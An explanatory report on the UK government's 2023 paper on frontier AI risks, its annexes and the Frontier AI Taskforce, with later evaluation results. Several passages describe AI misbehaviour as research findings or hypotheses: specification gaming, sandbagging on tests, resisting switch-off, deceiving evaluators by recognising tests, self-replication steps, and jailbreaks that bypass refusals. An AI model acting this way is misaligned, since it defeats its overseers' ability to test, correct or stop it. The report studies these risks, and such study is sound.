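# The UK government's 2023 paper "Capabilities and risks from frontier AI" and the Frontier AI Taskforce

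## How the papers were produced and what the Taskforce contributed

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on what the most capable AI systems of the time could do and the dangers they might bring. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it a week before the international AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two annexes accompanied the main paper, one looking ahead to 2025 and the other to 2030.

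In the same months, DSIT was building up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team set up to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. DSIT never credited the Taskforce with writing the main paper, and the Taskforce did not claim it in its progress reports. The Taskforce and the paper shared a department, a subject and some advisers, so some contribution is plausible, but nobody has documented one.

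### The three documents and their status

The government launched the set with a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which lists the set's three parts. The main paper has about 25 pages of text before its glossary, and its title page names no author. Its web edition, *Frontier AI*, has 279 footnotes.

Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence and possible futures. It has 132 numbered paragraphs and five scenarios for 2030. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is by far the shortest of the three papers and draws partly on UK intelligence assessments. DSIT and GO-Science both cited it as the work of HM Government, without naming a department.

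Sources differ on whether the papers were published on 25 or 26 October 2023. The web page for the set, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), gives 25 October. The press release has the same date at its foot, but its text refers to "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI. In April 2025 the government added Annex C, the full report on the 2030 scenarios.

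GO-Science headed Annex A "Not a statement of government policy", and DSIT put a similar disclaimer on the main paper, so the papers did not commit ministers to anything. GO-Science said it was not setting out policy responses and hoped readers would challenge its conclusions. A sentence in Annex A, such as one about the chance of human extinction, therefore summarises what officials heard from experts, and quoting it as the UK's position would be a mistake.

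Ministers still wanted the papers to be taken seriously. In the press release, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, called the UK "the first country in the world to formally summarise the risks" of the technology. That claim is slightly at odds with the disclaimers. Most likely, the government backed the papers as evidence for the summit without committing itself to a particular policy response.

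### What "frontier AI" covers

DSIT defined frontier AI for the summit, and GO-Science adopted the same wording. A frontier model must be general-purpose, meaning that it can do many different kinds of task, and must "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 the definition mainly covered the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A model that qualified then can stop qualifying as more capable models are released.

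The definition excludes powerful systems that do only one thing. DSIT's examples in the main paper were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which makes images from written descriptions. A chart in the main paper shows that the summit's scope was wider than the paper's and included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. DSIT also had to include AlphaFold2 when it discussed biological weapons, because a general-purpose model can operate such specialist tools and make them easier to use.

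Annex B is about generative AI, which GO-Science defined as systems that can create new content. That definition includes image generators such as DALL·E 3, which the main paper excludes. In one paragraph of Annex A, GO-Science wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the best current models. Readers comparing forecasts across the papers should check which kind of system each one concerns.

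### How the systems work

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by predicting it. As DSIT explained in the main paper, developers build them in two phases. In pre-training, the model goes through millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word (strictly, each next "token", a short sequence of characters). Its predictions are random at first, but the training process corrects its errors until it outperforms people at this task. The model also picks up skills in pre-training that nobody trained for separately, such as translation and writing computer code.

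Pre-training takes up the great majority of the computing power that goes into a model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on carefully selected data, either to make it better at a specialised task or to bring its behaviour closer to what they and their users want. DSIT put the total cost of developing a leading model in 2023 at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that, which matters for the risks because someone who could never afford to build a frontier model may still be able to modify one.

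An AI agent takes a long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one, whereas an LLM on its own answers a request with text. In 2023 researchers typically made agents by wrapping a model in a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model to write a plan and carry it out step by step, and gives it tools such as a web browser. DSIT's main example was AutoGPT, which prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into smaller tasks, pass those to other copies of itself, save notes to a memory and search the internet. DSIT acknowledged that such agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step.

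### The Taskforce

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, an unusually direct reporting line for a new team in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants.

Hogarth described the team's early months in a first progress report on 7 September, the day the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In June, DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience, which reached 50 by September and 150 by the second progress report on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

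The measure is flattering because a few senior hires raise it quickly, and neither report gives the number of researchers. The names of the recruits are informative, though. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance, and Rumman Chowdhury came to work on the social effects of AI.

Much of the Taskforce's capacity came from outside government. By the end of October it had 11 partner organisations:

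- ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which study severe risks from advanced models
- RAND and Gryphon Scientific, two research organisations, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm
- Faculty and Advai, two AI companies
- the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined, non-profits that work on how to govern AI

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had also promised the Taskforce access to their models, but on 30 October it was still working with companies to secure that access. The main paper had come out four days earlier, so the Taskforce's contribution to it, if any, is unlikely to have included a large programme of government testing on unreleased models.

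The Taskforce prepared research for the summit. It planned ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to continue the Taskforce's work on a longer-term footing, and the government set it up in November. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described the Taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has done the testing that the Taskforce was recruiting for, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research covering more than 30 frontier systems.

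### Who reviewed the main paper

DSIT thanked a panel of eight people for their comments on the main paper:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award
- Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI
- William Isaac of Google DeepMind
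- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models
- Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute
- John McDermid, a specialist in safety engineering at the University of York

The panel's members hold a wide range of views on how serious the more extreme risks are. DSIT stated in the main paper that the text did not represent the reviewers' views and that they "only provided comments for consideration". DSIT was free to ignore those comments and has not published them, so Bengio's or Narayanan's presence on the panel does not mean that he endorsed any particular passage.

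### The evidence on authorship

Most of the evidence for the Taskforce's involvement comes from overlaps in personnel. Bengio and Christiano reviewed the main paper and also sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. So did Alex van Someren, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, whom GO-Science thanked for his help with Annex A. It also thanked Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which became a Taskforce partner. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the Taskforce's board, was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, so the Taskforce was certainly in close touch with the people planning the event.

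This overlap between the Taskforce and the papers is weaker evidence because the field was small. The *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, lists a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI whose authors include Leung, whom the Taskforce hired; Divya Siddarth, whom it took on secondment; and Hooker, who reviewed the main paper. Three other authors, Shahar Avin, Lewis Ho and Anton Korinek, advised on Annex A. The same specialists worked on so many of that year's projects that some overlap was almost inevitable.

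The main paper's footnotes may also reflect a contribution from the Taskforce. None of the 279 footnotes mentions the Taskforce, but several cite its associates. Four cite an ARC Evals study of whether AI agents could carry out tasks relevant to surviving and copying themselves online. Two cite work on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. The Taskforce listed that work among recent publications by its team and partners. However, all of this research was public by October 2023, so a well-read official could have cited it without the Taskforce's help.

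The Taskforce's four demonstrations also match the main paper's themes. Three correspond to its risk headings (societal harms, misuse and loss of control), and the fourth, unpredictable progress, corresponds to its discussion of capabilities that appear unexpectedly. The summit's agenda is a simpler explanation for this than common authorship, since two teams preparing material for the same agenda would tend to organise it in the same way. According to the press release, the summit was to focus on misuse and loss of control, with further discussions on the effects of AI on society.

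Some evidence suggests that the Taskforce did not produce the main paper. Hogarth's second progress report, written as an update to investors, came out within days of the paper. It listed the team's achievements, including its hires, partners, demonstrations and even its support for a new supercomputer in Bristol, but did not mention the paper. The omission proves little by itself, but the report is where one would most expect the Taskforce to claim the paper as its work. Hogarth also referred to "the Taskforce and Summit teams" in DSIT as two groups. DSIT described the main paper as a text to support the summit, so the summit team is at least as likely to have produced it.

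GO-Science carried out the research for Annex A between April and September 2023, so the work had begun before Hogarth arrived. The annex's acknowledgements thank more than 40 named experts and officials from many public bodies, including DSIT and the intelligence agency GCHQ, but do not name the Taskforce.

Outside organisations have described their contributions modestly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing power and data, supplied several charts for the main paper. In its *2023 Impact Report*, it wrote that it had supported DSIT through "consultations and collaborations" and that DSIT discussed its work in the paper. GovAI reported that it had written memos for UK policymakers and seconded people to DSIT, but it did not include the paper in its list of more than 60 research outputs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) said that its report on AI and the life sciences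 had "helped inform" the discussion at the summit. DSIT cited that report in six footnotes before it was published and also cited forthcoming work by Epoch AI, so the drafters must have known, directly or through colleagues, what both groups were about to publish.

Even at the time there was some confusion about where the main paper came from. In its round-up *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, the Science Media Centre, a UK charity that collects comments from scientists for journalists, called the paper a "GO Science discussion paper", probably mixing it up with Annex A.

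The main paper's drafters are unknown, and so is the extent of the Taskforce's help. The Taskforce may have written whole sections, made a few comments on a draft, or contributed nothing. It is also unclear which officials compiled Annex B and which intelligence assessments they used. The main paper is most safely attributed to DSIT, the department that issued it.

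## The main paper's case for more research into AI risk

The UK government's main paper is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and DSIT argues only that this research is needed. It reasons that AI is improving quickly and will probably continue to do so, that nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, and that those systems could cause serious harm. It concludes that governments, companies and academics should study the risks now.

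DSIT said that it had concentrated on the evidence for risks, and that some experts thought the risks were overstated. It also named an "overarching" risk that people might lose trust in AI and so never get its benefits.

### Why DSIT expected progress to continue

DSIT traced recent progress to three inputs, namely computing power ("compute"), training data and better algorithms. It gave these growth rates:

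| Trend | Rate |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading systems | up 55 million-fold in a decade |
| Spending on that compute | up about 200% a year |
| Cost of a given amount of compute | down about 30% a year |
| Compute needed for the same result, thanks to better algorithms | roughly halving each year |
| Training data | up more than 50% a year |

A 55 million-fold rise in compute over ten years is nearly sixfold growth a year. Most of that growth came from developers spending more money, though chips also improved. Better algorithms have much the same effect as extra compute. If the compute needed for a result halves in a year, a developer with the same budget can reach results that would have cost twice as much the year before.

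DSIT expected rapid progress to continue for several more years because that progress had several independent causes. A shortage of chips, for example, would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or giving existing models better tools. DSIT was less confident about the years after 2030, when developers might run short of money and good training text. In a footnote, it calculated that a single training run would cost $150 billion if the reported $50 million cost of GPT-4's training compute tripled every year for seven years. The correct result is about $109 billion, but either amount would severely constrain developers.

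Developers kept buying compute largely because of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how well a model will guess the next word. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the 2022 paper from which DSIT took its chart, used this form:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but each further reduction in error of the same size takes a larger increase than the last.

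DSIT cared about prediction error because models with lower error tend to score better on broad tests of ability. But the formula does not predict which particular abilities a new model will have, because L is an average over all kinds of text. A model could become much better at one rare skill with hardly any change in L.

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree about why. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom DSIT cited as sceptics, argued that many apparent leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate from 11% to 60%. DSIT's point holds whether or not they are right, because a developer who can forecast only average performance cannot say beforehand which dangerous skills the next model will have.

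### The unsolved safety problems

DSIT listed "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make many harms more likely, and several of these are technical. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 users could often get round the refusals with simple changes of wording, known as jailbreaks.

Later tests by AISI found some improvement in safeguards. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. But they still found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested by late 2025. More capable models were not reliably harder to break (R² = 0.097). The difficulty depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defence.

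A deeper difficulty is the specification problem. Nobody can write a goal such as "be helpful and do no harm" directly in code, so developers train a model to score well on some measure of what people prefer. The model may then learn to score well without meeting the goal. DSIT cited a 2017 experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grasp a ball. It learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Even a perfect technical solution would not settle whose preferences a model should follow.

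Developers cannot find such faults by reading the model, which consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to human concepts. In 2023 researchers could explain only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. Developers therefore relied on testing, but no test can cover everything that people might ask of a general-purpose system, and the field had no agreed standards for testing. AISI later found that models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when researchers told them to, though it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

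Models are also hard to track after release. If a developer publishes a whole model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safety features, and the developer cannot recall it. Offering access only through a controlled interface is safer, but others can still use the model's answers to train an openly released model that lacks its safety features. DSIT gave the example of Alpaca, which researchers trained on answers from GPT-3.5.

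The remaining factors are economic. An AI company, like a polluter, bears only part of the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to invest in safety. Competition makes this worse, since a company that slows down to take precautions may lose its market. DSIT also worried about too little competition, because the enormous cost of training keeps small firms out and an early leader can use its customers' data to stay ahead. Breaking up a concentrated market could increase the pressure to skip precautions, and DSIT did not discuss how to balance the two concerns.

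### How societal harm and misuse could come about

Bias in hiring is an example of the societal harms. An employer screens applicants with a model that has learned from text reflecting past discrimination. Removing race and gender from the data has generally not worked, since a model can infer both from names and other details. A rejected applicant cannot find out whether bias affected the decision, because even the developer cannot trace how the model reached it. DSIT noted that such bias is itself an alignment failure, meaning the system behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The specification problem therefore matters for software in use today as well as for hypothetical future systems.

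Of the ways AI could be misused, DSIT wrote most about biology, cyberattacks and disinformation. A chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining the science at their level, helping them plan an experiment and suggesting what to do when it fails. It could also operate specialist tools that design proteins, or send instructions to an automated laboratory. Each of these would remove an obstacle that currently stops people without training from making such a weapon.

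DSIT judged that existing systems had a limited effect and wrote that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. It also admitted that studies showing models could provide dangerous information had not checked whether people could get the same help from a web search.

### The loss-of-control argument

DSIT described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. They might hand it over, or AI systems might take it.

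People could hand over control to AI gradually. A company that lets AI make decisions may operate more cheaply or quickly than its rivals, so the rivals do the same. People also tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Once much of the economy depends on AI, restoring human control becomes expensive and risky, even if many people can see that things are going wrong.

As evidence, DSIT cited recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, both of which organisations continue to use. These are narrow systems of a kind the paper otherwise leaves out. They show that people tolerate flawed automation, but they are weak evidence that people could become unable to reverse it.

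An AI system could take control only if it were disposed to act in ways that reduce human control and capable of succeeding when people try to stop it.

The disposition could come from a person who gives the system a harmful objective, such as preserving itself at any cost. It could also arise by accident, and this part of the argument has three steps:

1. Developers do not know how to prevent AI systems from acquiring unintended goals.
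2. Many possible goals are easier to achieve with less human control. A system that people can switch off, for instance, may never finish its task.
3. Future systems may consistently do whatever advances their goals.

The argument depends most on its third step, because a system with badly flawed training could still pose little danger of this kind if it only answered questions and did not pursue goals over time. DSIT wrote only that future systems "may" pursue such goals, though it also noted that many AI companies were trying to build agents, which pursue goals by design.

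DSIT pointed to early signs of capability in manipulation, cyber offence and self-replication. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one view of it. They were considerably more likely to agree with that view afterwards. The study is evidence that a model can influence people, but not that any model has the goal of doing so.

To cause a catastrophe, a system with both the disposition and the capability would still have to gain control of something important, such as military or financial systems. The two routes could combine, since a system would have less to seize if people had already handed over much of that control.

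DSIT hedged the argument heavily. It reported that many experts thought the likelihood of a permanent loss of control was "very low", while many others considered it a real possibility. It ended the discussion by calling this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It gave no probability for any of the steps or for the whole chain.

### AI agents since 2023

Three of DSIT's statements about the systems of 2023 can be checked against later measurements. One was that agents "struggle to perform most tasks". DSIT's evidence included tests by ARC Evals, in which four agents could not consistently list the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent recruits.

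AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

ARC Evals, now called METR, has produced the best-known measurements. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled contractors to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

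p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon", h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent can keep working.

By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put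 the long-run doubling time at seven months, so progress on these tasks has sped up since DSIT predicted it would continue. Epoch AI likewise found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked. Neither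 correction is nearly large enough to cancel the increase from minutes to about a working week.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, so they resemble work for a new freelancer. In November, METR added only a few tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design AI evaluations. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although the newest models had improved over the year. Most of the human completion times in the new set were estimates.

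Results from ordinary work are also less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The writer and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models could complete 80% of the time. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because these ratios rely on an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements, they may exaggerate the gap.

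DSIT's description of agents is therefore out of date for well-defined software tasks. DSIT also wrote that models lacked the detailed knowledge of a particular company or project that much real work requires, and this still seems to be part of the reason they do better on tests than in real jobs.

DSIT had also warned that AI might speed up AI research and leave less time to prepare. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, METR (2026) thought full automation of that research was unlikely, but was uncertain. Partial automation may already be speeding it up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), another METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

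### Self-replication

DSIT wrote that no existing system could survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without human help. AISI has since tested the skills this would require with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it running there. Some tasks require a model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider.

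AISI reported results on 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, and weakest at copying themselves and keeping their access.

Models achieved the 60% success rate on separate, simplified tasks, whereas a real escape would require a model to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so DSIT's statement still held in 2025, though by a smaller margin. AISI also had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. These results are evidence of growing capability, one of DSIT's two requirements, but provide little evidence about the other, disposition.

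### Biology compared with web search

The gap that DSIT identified in the biology research has begun to close. AISI asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Some used frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

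Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, not 47%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not give the underlying success rates, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. However, even the low end of the interval is a substantial advantage over web search.

Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. AISI checked selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. This may partly be because more motivated participants both asked more questions and worked more carefully. Models still struggled to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

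DSIT was right to call the question open in 2023. AISI's results support DSIT's expectation that models would become more useful to people without training, but the results do not show how much more likely a biological attack has become.

### What the argument supports

DSIT concluded that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research", and that countries should build a shared understanding of them. This conclusion is modest enough that someone who thinks loss of control very unlikely can accept it, because research could show whether they are right. But "regardless of likelihood" is too strong, since researchers' time is limited and some risks are too unlikely to deserve much of it. DSIT did not say how much research it wanted or what other work should be reduced to make room for it.

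DSIT made no policy proposals in the paper, such as licences for developers, compulsory testing, limits on releasing models openly or a slowdown in development. Yet the paper's account of the market suggests that research alone would not be enough. If companies neglect safety because other people bear the cost of accidents, better knowledge of the danger will not change their financial incentives. The usual remedies for that kind of market failure are taxes, liability and regulation.

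## What the two annexes forecast for 2025 and 2030

DSIT made its case for research without saying how probable any of the risks were. Annex B is more specific because it uses the vocabulary of British intelligence assessments, in which each word for likelihood stands for a range of percentages. Annex A extends further into the future and mostly uses scenarios, which describe what might happen but not how likely it is.

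### The probability yardstick

Annex B ends with the "probability yardstick" that the UK government's intelligence analysts use. The examples in this table come from the annex.

| Term | Probability | Example from Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open models are more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
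| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up work on technologies such as quantum computing |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks rise as AI becomes part of infrastructure |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less-skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them |

The ranges have gaps, so an analyst who puts an event at 22% has to choose between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely". Some of the annex's forecasts use words that are not on the scale. The government wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware, but didn't say less likely than what. It also wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, a forecast that no outcome could have proved wrong.

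The deadline is also vague. "By 2025" might mean the start or the end of that year, and one paragraph covers an 18-month period ending in about April 2025.

The annex's main message was that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. The government expected digital risks such as fraud and cyber-attacks to be the most likely and most harmful. It left military uses of AI out of the assessment.

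### Annex B's forecasts and the record

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign. AI had automated 80–90% of it, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). People did the rest, so this was not the full automation that the government had called unlikely. The government's forecast also covers the campaign only if "by 2025" meant by the end of that year.

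The forecast was therefore right, but mostly because of the word "fully". The government also wrote that experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection were "significantly less mature" than other uses of AI in hacking. A reader in 2023 would probably have pictured people doing most of the work in a 2025 intrusion, with AI writing the phishing emails. A forecast of how much of an attack AI could carry out would have been more useful, though much harder to get right.

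The forecast about open models, which anyone can download and modify, has also held. GO-Science found in 2026 that closed models had led throughout, and that open models matched them about three months later. Chinese companies had become the leading developers of open models, beginning in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

For security, the delay before open models match closed ones matters more than which is ahead, because developers cannot recall an open model. If the delay is three months, any dangerous ability in a closed model will soon be available in an open one. Annex B does not estimate the delay.

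The "almost certain" forecast about less-skilled attackers is the hardest to check. A single attack would make it true, but someone would have to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI. Some evidence supports it. Police and cybersecurity agencies in the US and Europe have reported attackers using AI to develop malware, improve scams and look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that North Korean operatives had used AI to get jobs fraudulently at large American companies on a greater scale. The AI Security Institute's experiment with virus protocols showed that AI can help novices with difficult technical work, though in biology and not hacking. The espionage campaign is weaker evidence because the group that ran it was probably not made up of beginners.

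### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

The government put the chance that AI would fully automate hacking at about 30%, and it did not happen. That is only weak evidence about whether 30% was a good estimate. A forecaster who said 5% would have given a 95% chance of it not happening, compared with the government's 70%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4. If AI had fully automated hacking, the outcome would have favoured the government's estimate by a factor of six.

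The proper test is calibration: collecting many forecasts that used the same word and counting how many came true. Annex B has too few forecasts for this. It uses "unlikely" on its own only twice, for the automation of hacking and for a slowdown in technological progress by 2025. Neither happened. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, there was a 49% chance that neither would happen, so the result is little evidence of either good or bad forecasting.

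A failed "almost certain" forecast would be more damaging, because such forecasts should fail at most one time in 20. But most of Annex B's forecasts at that level were very safe, such as the predictions that companies would release larger language models, that open models would improve and that some unanticipated risks would emerge.

### How GO-Science built its scenarios

GO-Science instead used scenarios in Annex A because it doubted that anyone could forecast AI to 2030 in numbers. It wrote that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and can miss things such as regulation, public acceptance and the effect of combining several AI systems. It consulted officials from many departments for the paper, as well as more than 50 experts, over 30 of whom helped with the scenarios.

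The full method appears in Annex C, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The team listed 27 things about the future of AI that were both important and uncertain, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how well countries cooperate

For each of these five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. The team narrowed them down through morphological analysis, a technique for finding which combinations of factors make sense together. The team checked every pair of outcomes for those that could not plausibly coexist. Ruling out one pair removes all eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied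 and interesting.

The vote means the five scenarios are not necessarily the most likely ones. GO-Science also left out largely benign futures and any new action by the UK government. It wanted officials to test their own policies against the scenarios, which would be difficult if the scenarios already contained policies or had no problems to solve. Most of the experts also thought a good outcome would require government intervention.

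All five scenarios assume that the government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science called "implausible" in Annex C. Anyone who reads them as a range of predictions will therefore overestimate how pessimistic officials were.

### The five scenarios

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. A high score for access means AI is widely available, and a high score for safety means it is safer.

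| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents, which cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Big companies' specialised systems replace workers in some sectors, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
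| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, and fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company releases what may be human-level AI, and nobody can fully test it | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow, businesses struggle to use AI, and investors move on | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The scenario "AI disrupts the workforce" has the highest safety score but still ends in unemployment and poverty. Because the harm comes from systems doing what their operators want, better technical safety would not help much.

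### "Advanced AI on a knife edge"

This scenario shows how the five uncertainties combine. On capability, new designs and more computing power bring rapid progress in the mid-2020s. Near 2030 a company claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which GO-Science defined as AI that performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. The system has long-term memory, makes multi-step plans and sets its own intermediate goals. It can control robots, and cautious tests suggest it may be able to improve itself.

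Only a big technology company could afford to build the system, and the company keeps its design secret, but most people can afford to use it, so use is high. Many people have AI personal assistants, AI is helping to solve major health problems, and some employers have shortened the working week. Countries and companies cooperated on safety during the 2020s, but the new system sets off a "dash for AI" that makes cooperation harder.

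The system has passed all the agreed checks, but its evaluators do not know whether it behaved well because it is safe or because it recognised that they were testing it. A deceptive system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would also pass. If safe and deceptive systems are both sure to pass, the evaluators cannot use the result to distinguish them, and running more tests of the same kind will not help. They would need a test that the system could not recognise, or a way to examine its internal workings.

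The safety score of 4 out of 5 is strange given that problem. It presumably reflects the developers' years of work on safeguards and the absence of any disaster. GO-Science changed the score drastically in 2026.

### Existential risk

Annex A's most contentious passage is about existential risk, which GO-Science defined as the risk of human extinction or societal collapse. GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI if people misused it, failed to control it or built it with the wrong goals. This is a weak claim, because it follows from the general uncertainty about AI and would be true even if the chance were tiny.

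GO-Science was more definite about the conditions for such harm. As in DSIT's account of loss of control, an AI system would need control over something such as weapons or the financial system, and the ability to defeat people's attempts to stop it. The harm could be indirect, for example if an AI system's actions started a war.

GO-Science described three pathways to catastrophe:

- **Misalignment:** a highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
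- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model underlies many essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
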